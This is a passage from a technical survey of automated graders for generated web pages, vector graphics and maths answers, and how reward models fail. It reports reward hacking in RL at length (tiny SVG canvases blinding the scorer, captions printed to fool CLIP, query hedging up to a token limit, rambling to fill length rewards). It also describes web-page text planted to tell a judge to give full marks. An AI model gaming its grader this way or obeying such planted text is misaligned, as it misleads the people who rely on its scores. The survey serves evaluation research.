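A video can show movement and several states of a page, which might make it much better evidence than code. In *WebVR*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. They asked models to recreate 175 web pages from screen recordings. An automated browser then scrolled through each new page, moved the pointer over its elements and recorded the result. The judge scored each page against a checklist of 32 to 248 visible details.

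For 50 of these recordings, five design experts chose which of two recreated pages was closer to the original. The table shows how often three judges made the same choice:

| Judge | Code only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78% | 86% | 96% |
| Average with checklist | 76.7% | 79.3% | 86.7% |
| Average without checklist | 59.3% | 66.7% | 64.0% |

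With the checklist, video beat code by only 2.6 points, or four judgments out of 150, and Gemini did better from code, so the test doesn't establish that video is better. Every judge did best with code and video together, but Gemini and Qwen gained only one pair over their better single input, while Kimi gained five. Kimi's 96% is also the highest of 18 results (three judges, three inputs, with and without a checklist), so it probably overstates the method's performance a little. The checklist mattered more than the choice between code and video, raising agreement from code alone by 17 points.

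The gap between code and video is small partly because a working page usually looks the way its code suggests. The code usually shows whether a section is missing, a colour is wrong or a picture doesn't respond to the pointer. Video has a decisive advantage when the code doesn't do what it seems to do. Dai and colleagues warn that a code-only judge may give high scores to a page whose errors leave the recording blank. But if most pages in a comparison work, such cases have little effect on the average.

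Judging from video also depends on what the judge can detect. Most models in *WebVR* received two frames per second, so an animation that lasts a third of a second can fall between two frames. Dai and colleagues found that judges given only the video were not sensitive enough to tell the best models apart.

Code can fill some of these gaps. It gives exact colours, wording and animation durations, and it includes menus that nobody opened during the recording. *WebVR*'s browser only scrolls and hovers, so the code is the judge's only evidence for anything that needs a click. Because reading code and watching video lead to different mistakes, a good judge can use one to check the other. But without a checklist, adding code to the video made Gemini and Qwen worse judges.

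### Judging one section at a time

People can scroll through a long page and read each part at full size, but an automated judge often gets the whole page as a single picture. *WebGen-V Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each page into sections, such as the header, a grid of products and the footer. Its program finds HTML containers that are more than 50 pixels tall when displayed, merges those that overlap, and takes a screenshot of each resulting section. The judge, GPT-5, receives these screenshots along with each section's text, images and style information.

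To test this, they deliberately damaged some sections of web pages by making text hard to read, shifting elements or distorting images. They recorded every change, so the right answers were known. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge finds most of the real faults and reports few false ones. F1 was 0.46 with a full-page screenshot and the raw HTML, and 0.78 when working section by section. For layout faults alone, it rose from 0.59 to 0.90.

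The new method changed both the pictures and the way the judge received the text, so the F1 scores don't show how much the close-up pictures contributed. A separate experiment suggests that they matter. When a model revised its pages using feedback based only on full-page screenshots, some aspects of the pages got worse. Feedback based on section pictures and the extracted text led to the largest improvements.

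In *DOne* (2026), human evaluators heavily penalised local flaws that hardly affected a recreated page's score on CLIP, a common automated measure of how similar two images are overall. One method got a reasonable CLIP score but markedly low human ratings.

### Scripting scrolls, clicks and typing

Screenshots of a page's sections don't show what happens after a click, so *RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plans the clicks in advance. In this test, models build a page from a written request and screenshots of one to five existing pages, perhaps taking the layout from one and the colours from another. The researchers break each request into separate points to check. A point about an interactive feature has to name the control and the action, for example "after clicking the 'Details' button" instead of "after expansion".

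A program turns these points into a script that scrolls, hovers, clicks and types on the finished page, waits up to 0.9 seconds for the page to change, and saves screenshots along the way. The program also measures what screenshots can't reliably show, such as whether a click changed anything in the page. It decides the clear-cut points itself and leaves the rest to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is given the screenshots and measurements but not the code.

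*RefCraft* tested what the measurements add by removing them, along with the record of actions, and leaving only the screenshots. The number of undecided checks on essential functions rose from 26 to 437 out of 918. Screenshots are hard to interpret without a record of what the script did, since two identical ones could mean that a button doesn't work or that the script never clicked it.

The full method still agrees with human experts less than they agree with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the experts' combined judgment was 0.64, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.72. For visual style, the figures were 0.47 and 0.65.

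### A Reserve button that does nothing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR-Bench*, planted 95 faults in 20 web applications to see whether agents would find them. One report concerned a Reserve button that should open the checkout but does nothing. Suppose the cause is a missing line of code that should connect the button to the checkout. The judge's chances then depend on the evidence it gets:

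| Evidence | What the judge receives | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One screenshot | A button with the right label, colour and position | The button looks fine |
| Code | A correct button and a correct checkout, with nothing linking them | The button is broken, if the judge notices the missing line |
| Screenshots before and after a click | The same picture twice | The button is broken, if the click landed on it |
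| The same screenshots and a record of the click | The click landed and nothing changed | The button is broken |

Even with the last kind of evidence, the judge has to know what should have happened. After a report that the button did nothing, a coding agent made it scroll to the list of rooms. The original page didn't do that, though it may be a reasonable design. A test that only checks whether a click changes something would pass it.

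In the main experiment, the agents had 300 actions and no list of things to test. The best one, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, found 72.6% of the faults, although the faulty elements had appeared on its screen in 94.7% of cases. Six models with simpler software around them found between 6.3% and 42.1%. On average, those six found 37.9% of the controls that did nothing when clicked. In 73% of the cases where such a control was on the screen and the agent missed the fault, the agent had never clicked it.

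Clicking wasn't always enough, because agents sometimes explained a fault away. One created an item, saw that the dialog stayed open and assumed this was meant for creating several in a row. Another entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX (420) and noted that it "works normally".

Faults that show up only on a later screen are the hardest to find. Claude Code found half of them, compared with 74.7% of those visible straight away. In *RefCraft*, Grok 4.6 built a music sequencer that looked right but didn't save the user's edits. To notice this, a judge has to make an edit, save it and check whether it is still there.

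### Costs and limits of judging from the screen

An agent that looks at the page after every action needs a model call each time. With 30 actions on each of two pages, the 6,858 pairs in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* could take more than 411,000 calls. Chi and colleagues call cost one of the biggest bottlenecks, so they mostly used a cheaper model. An agent can instead plan all its actions at once, or a program can click at random. Random clicking captured part of the benefit without any model calls to choose actions, but it works poorly for games. The expense matters even more when developers use screenshots as a training reward, because they have to render and judge every page the policy produces.

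Most comparisons also use a single window size. *WebVR* recorded its pages at 2560 × 1440 pixels, where text that overlaps on a phone may have plenty of room. *RefCraft* also measures pages at widths of 1280, 768 and 390 pixels, the last about as narrow as a phone. It tests them with unusual content too, such as a list with 300 rows or an unbroken string of 80 characters.

No script can visit every state of a page. A page with just ten on/off settings has 1,024 combinations, and *RefCraft* plans at most eight states per page. In one *GUITAR-Bench* application, the Create button stopped working whenever the search box contained text. None of the six models in the simpler setup found any fault of this kind, because triggering one takes a particular sequence of actions.

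Small print becomes hard to read when software shrinks a screenshot of a long page to fit the judge's input. If a page 10,000 pixels tall is reduced to 2,000 pixels, letters 15 pixels high shrink to 3 and are practically unreadable. Separate screenshots of each section avoid this, but *WebGen-V* reports that GPT-5 could handle only about 50 images, and that Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.1 got worse beyond 30.

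Finally, a page can contain text addressed to the judge. A screenshot leaves out code comments and white text on a white background, much as an OCR check of a PDF ignores a hidden text layer. *RefCraft* withholds the code because it can contain claims of success, for example that the page fully follows the requested colours, and this also keeps such hidden text from the judge. But a screenshot includes any visible sentence that tells the judge to award full marks. A person would find such a sentence odd but might never see it, because it could be at the bottom of a very long page or appear only after a series of clicks that an automated tester is more likely to make than a customer. An agent that operates the page is more exposed than a judge that only looks at pictures, because the text might also influence where the agent clicks.

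A page could even show an automated browser different content from what people see, as spammers did to search engines with cloaking, so the evaluator's browser should identify itself as an ordinary one.

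## Training models on rendered graphics and pages

Judges like these also provide rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit their mistakes. Some developers therefore render each output during training and score the image instead of the code.

### What a score on the code misses

Much of this work uses SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions, sizes and colours. A model usually learns to write SVG by imitation. It gets a picture and code that draws it, and training makes each token of that code more probable. This rewards the model for matching the text, which is a poor guide to matching the picture. A square written as a rectangle looks identical to one written as a line through four corners, but the two versions share few tokens. One extra zero can make a circle ten times too wide, so that it covers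 everything else, even though every other token is correct.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *UI2Code^N* that the same web page code can render differently depending on the browser's default settings, the available fonts and the screen's pixel density.

Simple checks on code can fail badly as a reward. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write web apps and rewarded it only for passing a compiler and a linter, a program that looks for common coding mistakes. The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to write apps that showed a blank page. Its crop rotation planner, for example, began with a heading and two labelled input fields, followed by repeated, meaningless words.

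A language-model judge that read the code solved this problem. A second judge that looked at screenshots improved the apps further, but the researchers consider it optional. So a judge's guess at what the code will draw can be good enough for a useful reward. (They ran most configurations only once, so small differences between them mean little.)

Imitation works because training can use calculus to find how each of the model's internal numbers affects the probability of the right token. This calculation can't extend to the finished picture, because the model picks actual tokens and a separate program draws them. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each picture.

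### From code to picture to reward

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, used this to train models that look at a picture and write SVG code to reproduce it. They started with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both images and text, and first trained it by imitation on 1.7 million pairs of pictures and code. Each round of reinforcement learning then had four steps:

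1. The policy writes 64 different SVG files for each of 32 pictures, or 2,048 files in total.
2. A program called CairoSVG renders every file.
3. The reward function compares each rendering with the original picture and also measures the length of the code.
4. The training algorithm compares each file's reward with the average for the 64 files of the same picture and updates the policy.

This ran for 500 rounds and took about three days on 32 graphics processors. The imitation stage was essential, because a model that hardly ever draws anything sensible produces few good drawings to reward. Reinforcement learning alone reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's pixel error, the average squared difference between the two pictures, from 23.10 to only 14.23. Imitation alone reduced it to 8.60, and both together reduced it to 4.42.

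The reward is a weighted sum of several parts:

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pixels | The difference between the two pictures at each pixel, after adjusting both to the same average brightness and contrast |
| Edges | The same difference for the outlines of the two pictures, thickened and blurred |
| Content | How similar the two pictures are according to DreamSim, which combines three image-recognition models |
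| Length | The number of tokens, compared with the original SVG file |

The pixel part of the reward is 1 minus the mean squared difference, limited to the range from −1 to 1. For pictures adjusted in this way, the mean squared difference equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their pixels, so this part of the reward is 2ρ − 1. A perfect copy gets 1, a correlation of 0.5 gets 0, and an unrelated picture gets −1. The adjustment stops differences in exposure from dominating the score, but it also gives a faded copy with the right shapes full marks on this part, even though a person would notice the fading.

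### Results on four test sets

This table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results before and after reinforcement learning. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness, and content similarity comes from DINO, an image-recognition model. Higher scores are better for both.

| Test set | Pixel error | Structural similarity | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult pictures | 8.60 → 4.01 | 79.40 → 89.18 | 93.00 → 96.31 |
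| Emoji | 6.39 → 4.93 | 81.85 → 73.87 | 90.99 → 93.50 |
| Fonts | 7.71 → 4.73 | 88.88 → 88.11 | 91.12 → 93.73 |
| Icons | 6.16 → 7.38 | 88.34 → 81.64 | 85.22 → 90.04 |

The model had not trained on emoji, fonts or icons, so lower pixel errors on two of these sets are a good sign. The code also became much shorter. On the difficult pictures, it went from about 2,800 tokens longer than the original file to about 250 tokens longer.

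Rodriguez and colleagues write that every measure improved on emoji and fonts, but structural similarity fell on both in their results. They attribute the fall on icons to thin lines on white backgrounds, where a tiny shift changes many pixels. They don't explain the larger fall on emoji. Pixel error and content similarity are close to what the reward measured, so their improvement is less surprising. LPIPS, a perceptual measure that was not in the reward, improved on all four sets.

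The model also had five attempts at each test picture, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest pixel error. Someone who asks for a single drawing will probably get somewhat worse results.

### Three high scores for bad drawings

During development, the policy found three ways to raise its reward without drawing better.

The first involved the size of the picture. An SVG file specifies its own drawing area, and the software originally used this area to set the resolution of the comparison. The policy began to write files with an area of one unit by one unit. The renderer produced a tiny picture, the software shrank the original to match, and hardly any detail remained to compare. For example, if an original is black on the left and white on the right, and a drawing has the two sides swapped, both become the same grey when shrunk to a single pixel.

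This is grader blindness, because very different drawings produce the same grader view, and the policy caused it through a number in its own output. A person would notice that the drawing looks wrong, because a browser can display an SVG file at any size. The researchers fixed the problem by rendering every drawing at the size and proportions of the input picture.

The second failure appeared when they trained a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, to draw from written descriptions. Part of the reward came from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP also responds to writing inside pictures, so Qwen3-8B learned to use SVG's text command to print the description in the image. A person would recognize that this was a caption and not the requested drawing. The image given to CLIP also showed the caption, so better rendering couldn't have helped.

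Rodriguez and colleagues now remove text elements before rendering. They also added a judge that assesses whether the rendered picture resembles the description. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trick and a stricter fix, which gives zero reward to any drawing with a text element.

Each fix has a drawback. If the software removes text only from the copy it scores, training doesn't discourage the model from adding captions, and users will still see them. Deleting invisible characters before scoring has the same problem. Giving zero reward to drawings that contain text does discourage captions, but it also penalises legitimate lettering, such as the word on a stop sign. Neither fix would catch a model that draws letters out of lines. *RULER* (2026) has its judge decide whether text is acceptable, with scoring guidelines that penalise using text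 in place of a drawing.

The third failure came from the length part of the reward, which doesn't depend on the picture at all. If L is the length of the policy's code and R the length of the original file, the length reward is 1 − (max(0, L − R/2) / R)², with a minimum of −1:

| Length of the code | Length reward |
|---|---|
| Twice the original | −1 |
| One and a half times | 0 |
| Same as the original | 0.75 |
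| Half | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 |

The policy wrote shorter and shorter files until training collapsed and its output became unusable. According to the researchers, the reward kept rising as files shrank below half the original length, but the published formula gives the same full score to every file at or below that length. The formula does reward shortening down to half, and nothing in this part of the reward pushes the length back up below that point, so updates that favour short files could overshoot.

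The first attempt gave a reward of −1 to any file below half the original length. Training was more stable when the length term started with a weight of 0.1 and was raised once the policy could draw well. A person wouldn't notice the code getting shorter at first, while the picture stayed the same, but would notice when parts of the drawing went missing.

Later projects have had trouble with both too many shapes and too few. *RefineSVG* (2026) reports that its policy tended to add redundant shapes that made the code longer without improving the picture. *GVR-Coder* (2026) subtracts a sixth of its visual reward for each defect. This penalty favours very simple drawings, which have fewer places for a defect, so a second reward compares the number of shapes with that in a reference drawing.

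### ReLook's zero for failed pages

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to web pages. The policy writes a page, and software opens it in an automated browser and takes three screenshots at one-second intervals, the first after the page loads. A larger model, the critic, receives the request, the code and the screenshots and gives a visual score between 0 and 1.

The reward is this visual score multiplied by a length factor. The factor is 1 for outputs under 12,000 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 14,000. A page with a visual score of 0.6 and an output of 13,000 tokens gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If any screenshot is invalid, for example because the page failed to render or took too long, the visual score is 0 and so is the reward. If the reward were a weighted sum instead, a failed page could still get points for being short.

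The critic also reads the code, so without the zero rule it might reward a page that looks plausible in the code but never appears. However, a page can load without an error and stay white, like the apps that passed the compiler and linter, and the critic then has to notice that it is blank. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly tells its judge to give zero for both blank and corrupted images.

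The share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80% during training. Li and colleagues credit the zero rule and an instruction in every prompt to write code that a browser can run, but don't report how much each contributed. The instruction probably mattered most for difficult tasks. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task, and if all eight get zero, the comparison provides no training signal. All eight fail less than 2% of the time when each attempt has a 40% chance of rendering, but about 66% of the time when each has a 5% chance.

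The critic also writes advice, which the policy can use to revise its page. At first, the researchers gave a negative reward to revisions that made the page worse, which led the policy to revise less often. They then dropped the penalty and accepted a revision only if it beat the best score so far, with up to ten attempts. They don't score accepted revisions a second time, so some may be accepted only because they happened to score too high.

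The table shows how the visual scores of one policy, Qwen2.5-7B, improved on 300 test tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different model from the critic, gave these scores.

| Training | Visual score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 21.59 |
| Visual reward | 24.89 |
| Visual reward and zero rule | 25.84 |
| Visual reward, zero rule and accepting only better revisions | 27.88 |

The trained model still needs the critic's advice during each task to reach its best score, and each task then takes about 123 seconds. Without the advice, it scores 25.44 and takes 18 seconds. The small model improved with this training but remained well behind GPT-4o, which scored 33.25 without it.

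For 100 tasks, five people also compared the pages the model produced before and after training. By majority vote, the trained model was better on 50, equal on 30 and worse on 20. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Training only on the visual reward didn't make pages work better. The model passed 63.25% of functional tests, down from 65% before training, while the complete system passed 67.5%. *WebUIProof* (2026) rewards working pages directly by having an agent fill in forms and click through each page during training, and it adds a small bonus for code with working interactive parts.

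### Keeping the rendering settings from the policy

Rendering brings the grader closer to the human view only if the policy can't choose the rendering settings. In the first failure, the scorer received a real rendering of the policy's code, but at a size no person would have used.

Size is only one of these settings. *Back2Struct* (2026) renders every drawing on a white canvas at the target picture's resolution, and *RULER* always uses 512 × 512 pixels on white. *GeoSVG-RL* (2026) renders in a real browser to get the text size right, and also deducts points for shapes that extend beyond the canvas.

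ReLook's browser runs without network access and uses local copies of fonts and images and fixed settings for timers and animations, so the same page always produces the same screenshots. But each screenshot covers the whole page, so the policy still determines the image's height and might make the text too small for the critic to read. A page that breaks after three seconds would also look fine in all three screenshots. The ReLook paper doesn't report either problem.

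Scoring every output under the same settings can miss differences that people see, because they view pages and drawings in many different ways. An SVG drawing usually has a transparent background, so white shapes that are invisible on the scorer's white canvas may stand out on a dark website. A policy could also fix every element of a page at an exact pixel position, which would look right at the window size used in training but wrong on a phone. Yang and colleagues checked for this in *UI2Code^N*, which trains a model to recreate web pages from screenshots. The share of elements with such positions was 0.7% before reinforcement learning and 0.5% after, so their policy hadn't learned to do this. Varying the window size and background during training would protect against these problems more directly, though it means rendering every output several times.

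### Scorers that misjudge what they see

Even with the right picture, the scorer may overlook what a person would notice. When Yang and colleagues used CLIP similarity as the reward for recreating pages, results on both of their tests were worse than without any reinforcement learning. CLIP similarity mostly reflects overall resemblance and is not very sensitive to layout. Using scores from a vision-language judge helped a little. The best method was to have the judge compare the attempts with one another and to base each attempt's reward on how many comparisons it won, since absolute scores vary too much. Charts need even more precision. *Chart2SVG* (2026) points out that a small error in a bar or an axis label can change the data while the chart still looks similar overall.

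The clearest evidence comes from models that generate images directly, with no code for the scorer to misread. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with each of four rewards: a model of human preferences, an object detector, both together, and a model that checks whether the picture matches the request. All four led to distorted pictures, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Training with the preference model also produced garish colours, while training with the object detector produced simple scenes with little besides the requested objects.

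They then collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one distorted, and tested eight existing scorers on them. Depending on the scorer, the clean picture got the higher score in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting each tie as half a pair. Guessing would give 50%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because it still detects a bent racket as a racket.

Hong and colleagues built an additional scorer by optimising the instructions for a vision-language model until it could tell clean pictures from distorted ones. It chose correctly in 80% of the same pairs. Adding it to the reward made pictures more realistic in every setup they tried, although it sometimes lowered their aesthetic scores. It still scored the distorted picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a policy trained with it could still learn many distortions.

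## Graders that read only part of an output

A grader can receive an output in the right form and still not receive all of it. This can happen at three points:

| Cut | What happens | What the grader misses |
|---|---|---|
| Generation cut | The model reaches a token limit and stops in the middle of its answer | The rest, which never exists |
| Reading cut | The model finishes, but software passes only the first part to the grader | Everything after the limit |
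| Extraction cut | A script looks for the final answer and ignores everything else | The working, and sometimes the answer too |

In the notation of the first section, a generation cut changes the output D itself. A person who looks at D sees the same unfinished text as the grader, but a user with a higher limit would have received a complete answer. Reading and extraction cuts change only g(D), so the grader doesn't receive whatever they remove.

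### A search rewriter that ran into its limit

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries for a large short-video platform. When someone searches right after watching a video, the model uses the query and the video to write a fuller query. Users never see the rewritten query. A relevance model, which scores how well a video fits a query, uses it to help rank the results.

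The same relevance model supplied the training reward. The policy generated 30 rewrites for each search, and a rewrite got a high reward if it was more relevant to videos that people tended to click than to videos they tended to ignore. Training then made the two rewrites with the highest rewards more likely relative to the two with the lowest.

The same 30-token limit applied to generation and to what the relevance model read. If a rewrite was unfinished at token 30, the relevance model scored the fragment as if it were complete. A policy therefore incurred no penalty for regularly running over the limit.

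During a pilot, the rewrites got longer from week to week, and the share that hit the limit rose sharply. Wen and colleagues found that the policy had learned to hedge by adding phrases for several things the user might have meant. In an invented example, the policy rewrites "apple" after a baking video as "apple pie recipe or apple cake or baked apples". The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with a video. Hedging raised the scores of clicked videos more than those of ignored ones, because clicked videos usually covered more of the possible meanings.

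The reward kept rising throughout because hedging increased it and there was no penalty for hitting the limit. The developers noticed the problem only because they also tracked the average length and the share of rewrites that were cut off, which were not part of the reward.

### Two small penalties

Wen and colleagues then multiplied the original reward by two factors:

new reward = original reward × min(25/L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^c

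L is the length in tokens, and c is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. The first factor discourages hedging within the limit, and the second penalizes exceeding it.

| Rewrite | Length factor | Cut factor | Share of the reward it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, finished | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 30 tokens, finished | 0.991 | 1 | 99.1% |
| 30 tokens, cut off | 0.991 | 0.98 | 97.1% |

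A loss of 2.9% can still matter because training depends on how the rewrites rank. Suppose, using invented rewards, that a cut rewrite gets 1.25 and a finished 20-token rewrite gets 1.23. The penalty lowers the first reward to 1.21, so the finished rewrite ranks higher.

But hedging can still raise the overall reward. The original reward is P^1.1/N × (P/R)^0.05, where P, N and R are the average relevance scores for clicked, ignored and random videos. If a hedge raises P by 3% and leaves N and R unchanged, the original reward rises by about 3.5%, which more than offsets the full penalty.

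To test the penalty, Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same week of data and compared them on the following week:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos (P) | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The average is shorter because fewer rewrites hit the limit. If every rewrite that was cut off counts as 30 tokens, the finished ones averaged about 16 tokens without the penalty and 18 or 19 with it.

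Relevance to clicked videos also improved, which is a little surprising because hedging was supposed to raise it. The policy may have converged on an easy gain and missed better rewrites, but one pair of training runs can't establish that. Wen and colleagues also don't report whether the hedged rewrites gave users worse search results.

The platform now retrains the model every week. A new version replaces the old one only if three reward measures improve and four other measures, including length and the share of cut rewrites, stay within set bounds. Over five months, 16 of 20 versions passed. Three of the four rejected versions failed on the measures outside the reward.

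### Correct solutions that run out of room

CoRe's grader gave cut rewrites too much credit, but a maths solution that is cut off usually gets too little. A model works through a problem step by step and states the result at the end. If it reaches the length limit one line before the result, the grading script finds no answer and gives zero, as it would for a wrong solution, even though a person reading the solution could see that it was nearly complete.

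Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school maths problems. Only the token limit changed:

| Limit in tokens | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of answers were complete but 51.55% counted as correct, so at least a tenth of all answers were cut off and still marked correct. Presumably the model had already stated the result before it reached the limit. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed just seven final answers.

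In reinforcement learning, a token limit that is too low can stop learning altogether. *What Broke & Why* (2026), another book by Verma, describes training a model to solve a puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. With a limit of 256 tokens, every attempt was cut off and failed, so the algorithm had no differences in reward to learn from. The flat reward looked like a fault in the reward function or the algorithm. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

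Much higher limits don't always solve the problem, because reasoning models write much more. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a model hit a limit of about 32,000 tokens in 22.55% of its answers before training and 6.54% afterwards.

### A reward that filled the limit

Some rewards lead a policy to write answers that run into the length limit. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested a reward that another group had proposed to encourage longer reasoning. It was the answer's length divided by the maximum length, plus a reward for being correct. By training step 54, the 3,072-token limit was cutting off 52.9% of the answers, and accuracy had fallen badly.

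This is unsurprising given the formula. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the policy solves a problem half the time, using 1,000 tokens. Its attempts earn 0.33 points for length and an average of 0.5 for correctness, or 0.83 in total. An answer that rambles until it reaches the token limit earns a full point for length alone. On any problem the policy rarely solves, rambling therefore earns a higher reward than trying to solve it.

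Xin and colleagues' own length reward peaks at half the limit and falls to −1 at the limit. When they moved the peak to the limit, answers quickly grew until they were cut off again.

Xin and colleagues combined this length reward with a check on the answer's format, and never compared the answer with the correct solution. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.8% on three maths tests, compared with 53.0% after training on correctness. On five other models, the method reached between 92% and 105% of the score from correctness training. They think that training mostly brings out abilities the models already have. A grader that reads very little can therefore be useful, as long as what it reads correlates with good work and the policy has no easy way to fake it.

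### Penalising or ignoring unfinished answers

One way to avoid unfairly giving zero to a correct but unfinished solution is to leave unfinished answers out of training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At the start of the main training run for a maths model, the limit cut off about 40% of the answers.

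Under this scoring, overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of the finished ones. If 60% finish and half of those are correct, overall accuracy is 30%. If 90% finish and 45% of those are correct, it rises to 40.5%, even though the finished answers are less accurate. Similarly, during the first 100 steps of the training run, overall accuracy rose because far fewer answers were cut off, while accuracy among finished answers dropped sharply.

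He and colleagues compared three ways to treat unfinished answers. Take four attempts at the same problem, one correct, one wrong and two unfinished. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group's average, before the algorithm adjusts for how much the rewards vary:

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Each unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count unfinished answers as wrong | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
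| Include them in the average, then ignore them | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Leave them out completely | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With unfinished answers left out entirely, accuracy among finished answers kept rising, but more and more answers ran over the limit and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. It resembles CoRe's problem, since a policy that fails to finish a hard problem is not penalized. Including unfinished answers only in the average gave results in between.

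When tested with room for about 32,000 tokens, the trained models reached the same accuracy under all three treatments. Counting unfinished answers as wrong also taught the model to write more concisely, so He and colleagues chose that option. In the main run, this first stage of training cut the average answer from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens at similar accuracy. The early penalty did no lasting harm, since later stages with higher limits let answers grow again and improved accuracy.

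Other results are less clear. *DLER* (2025) finds that a strict cutoff makes rewards vary more, which distorts the comparison within each group and lowers accuracy. Adjusting for variation across the whole batch instead of each group helped. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites work in which ignoring unfinished answers helped with short limits but not with long ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise used in a training method called DAPO, in which a penalty starts at a safe length and grows gradually towards the limit.

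The right choice probably depends on whether users' answers will be cut off at the same limit. If they will, an unfinished solution is a failure. If users' answers can run longer, scoring it zero is a grading mistake, though apparently one that a policy can recover from.

### When a script can't find the answer

Even a finished, correct solution can score zero if the script looks for the answer in the wrong place. Verma saved one set of answers from Qwen3-8B and scored it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign before a number at the end, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate results.

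A much larger case is the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models run by the company Hugging Face. Its hardest maths test had 1,324 problems, and models had to end each answer with a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is" and finished with "I hope it is correct". In October 2024, the user ChuckMcSneed pointed out in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that the model's maths score was strangely low. The leaderboard team replied that correct answers without the required sentence didn't count.

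Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes replacing the grading script and rescoring all 3,751 models. The old script missed answers such as "So it's 1/9" or a 5 in a box. Even when it found the answer, it could fail to match 0.333333 to 1/3 or "k = 1" to 1.

The average model was credited with 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled. Those for DeepSeek almost tripled, because its models usually put their answers in a box, which the old script couldn't read. The top 20 in maths changed completely. In the overall ranking, which included other subjects, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

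Better extraction doesn't always change a ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved the extraction of answers in Korean and rescored every model, but the rankings by category hardly changed. Extraction errors distort a ranking when they affect some models much more than others, as they did with DeepSeek's boxes.

The old leaderboard rule measured whether a model followed the format of the examples, which can matter when a program uses the answers. But someone who reads the ranking to find a model that is good at maths is unlikely to care how reliably it writes the phrase "I hope it is correct".

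In training, such errors slow learning, and policies adapt to them. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 226,000 rejected answers found 38.5% were correct. Some policies learned to add a box so that the checker would accept their answers, which is harmless. In one experiment, a policy switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English, which would inconvenience English-speaking users.

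Extraction can also give too much credit, because the script doesn't check the working. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks, though a person reading it would object.

### Reward models trained on half an answer

After these cases, one might expect that a grader should always see the whole output. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that it often makes little difference. They took pairs of answers with a record of which one was better, kept only the beginning of each answer, and trained reward models on these fragments. The table shows how often the models then picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test:

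| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 55.62% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 67.12% |

Training on the first half of each answer worked about as well as training on full answers in three cases and clearly better with the RLHFlow data. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.84% to 83.74%. With the Skywork data, accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 80.73% with full answers to 73.18% with half of each answer and 70.39% with 40%, a loss that isn't visible in the totals.

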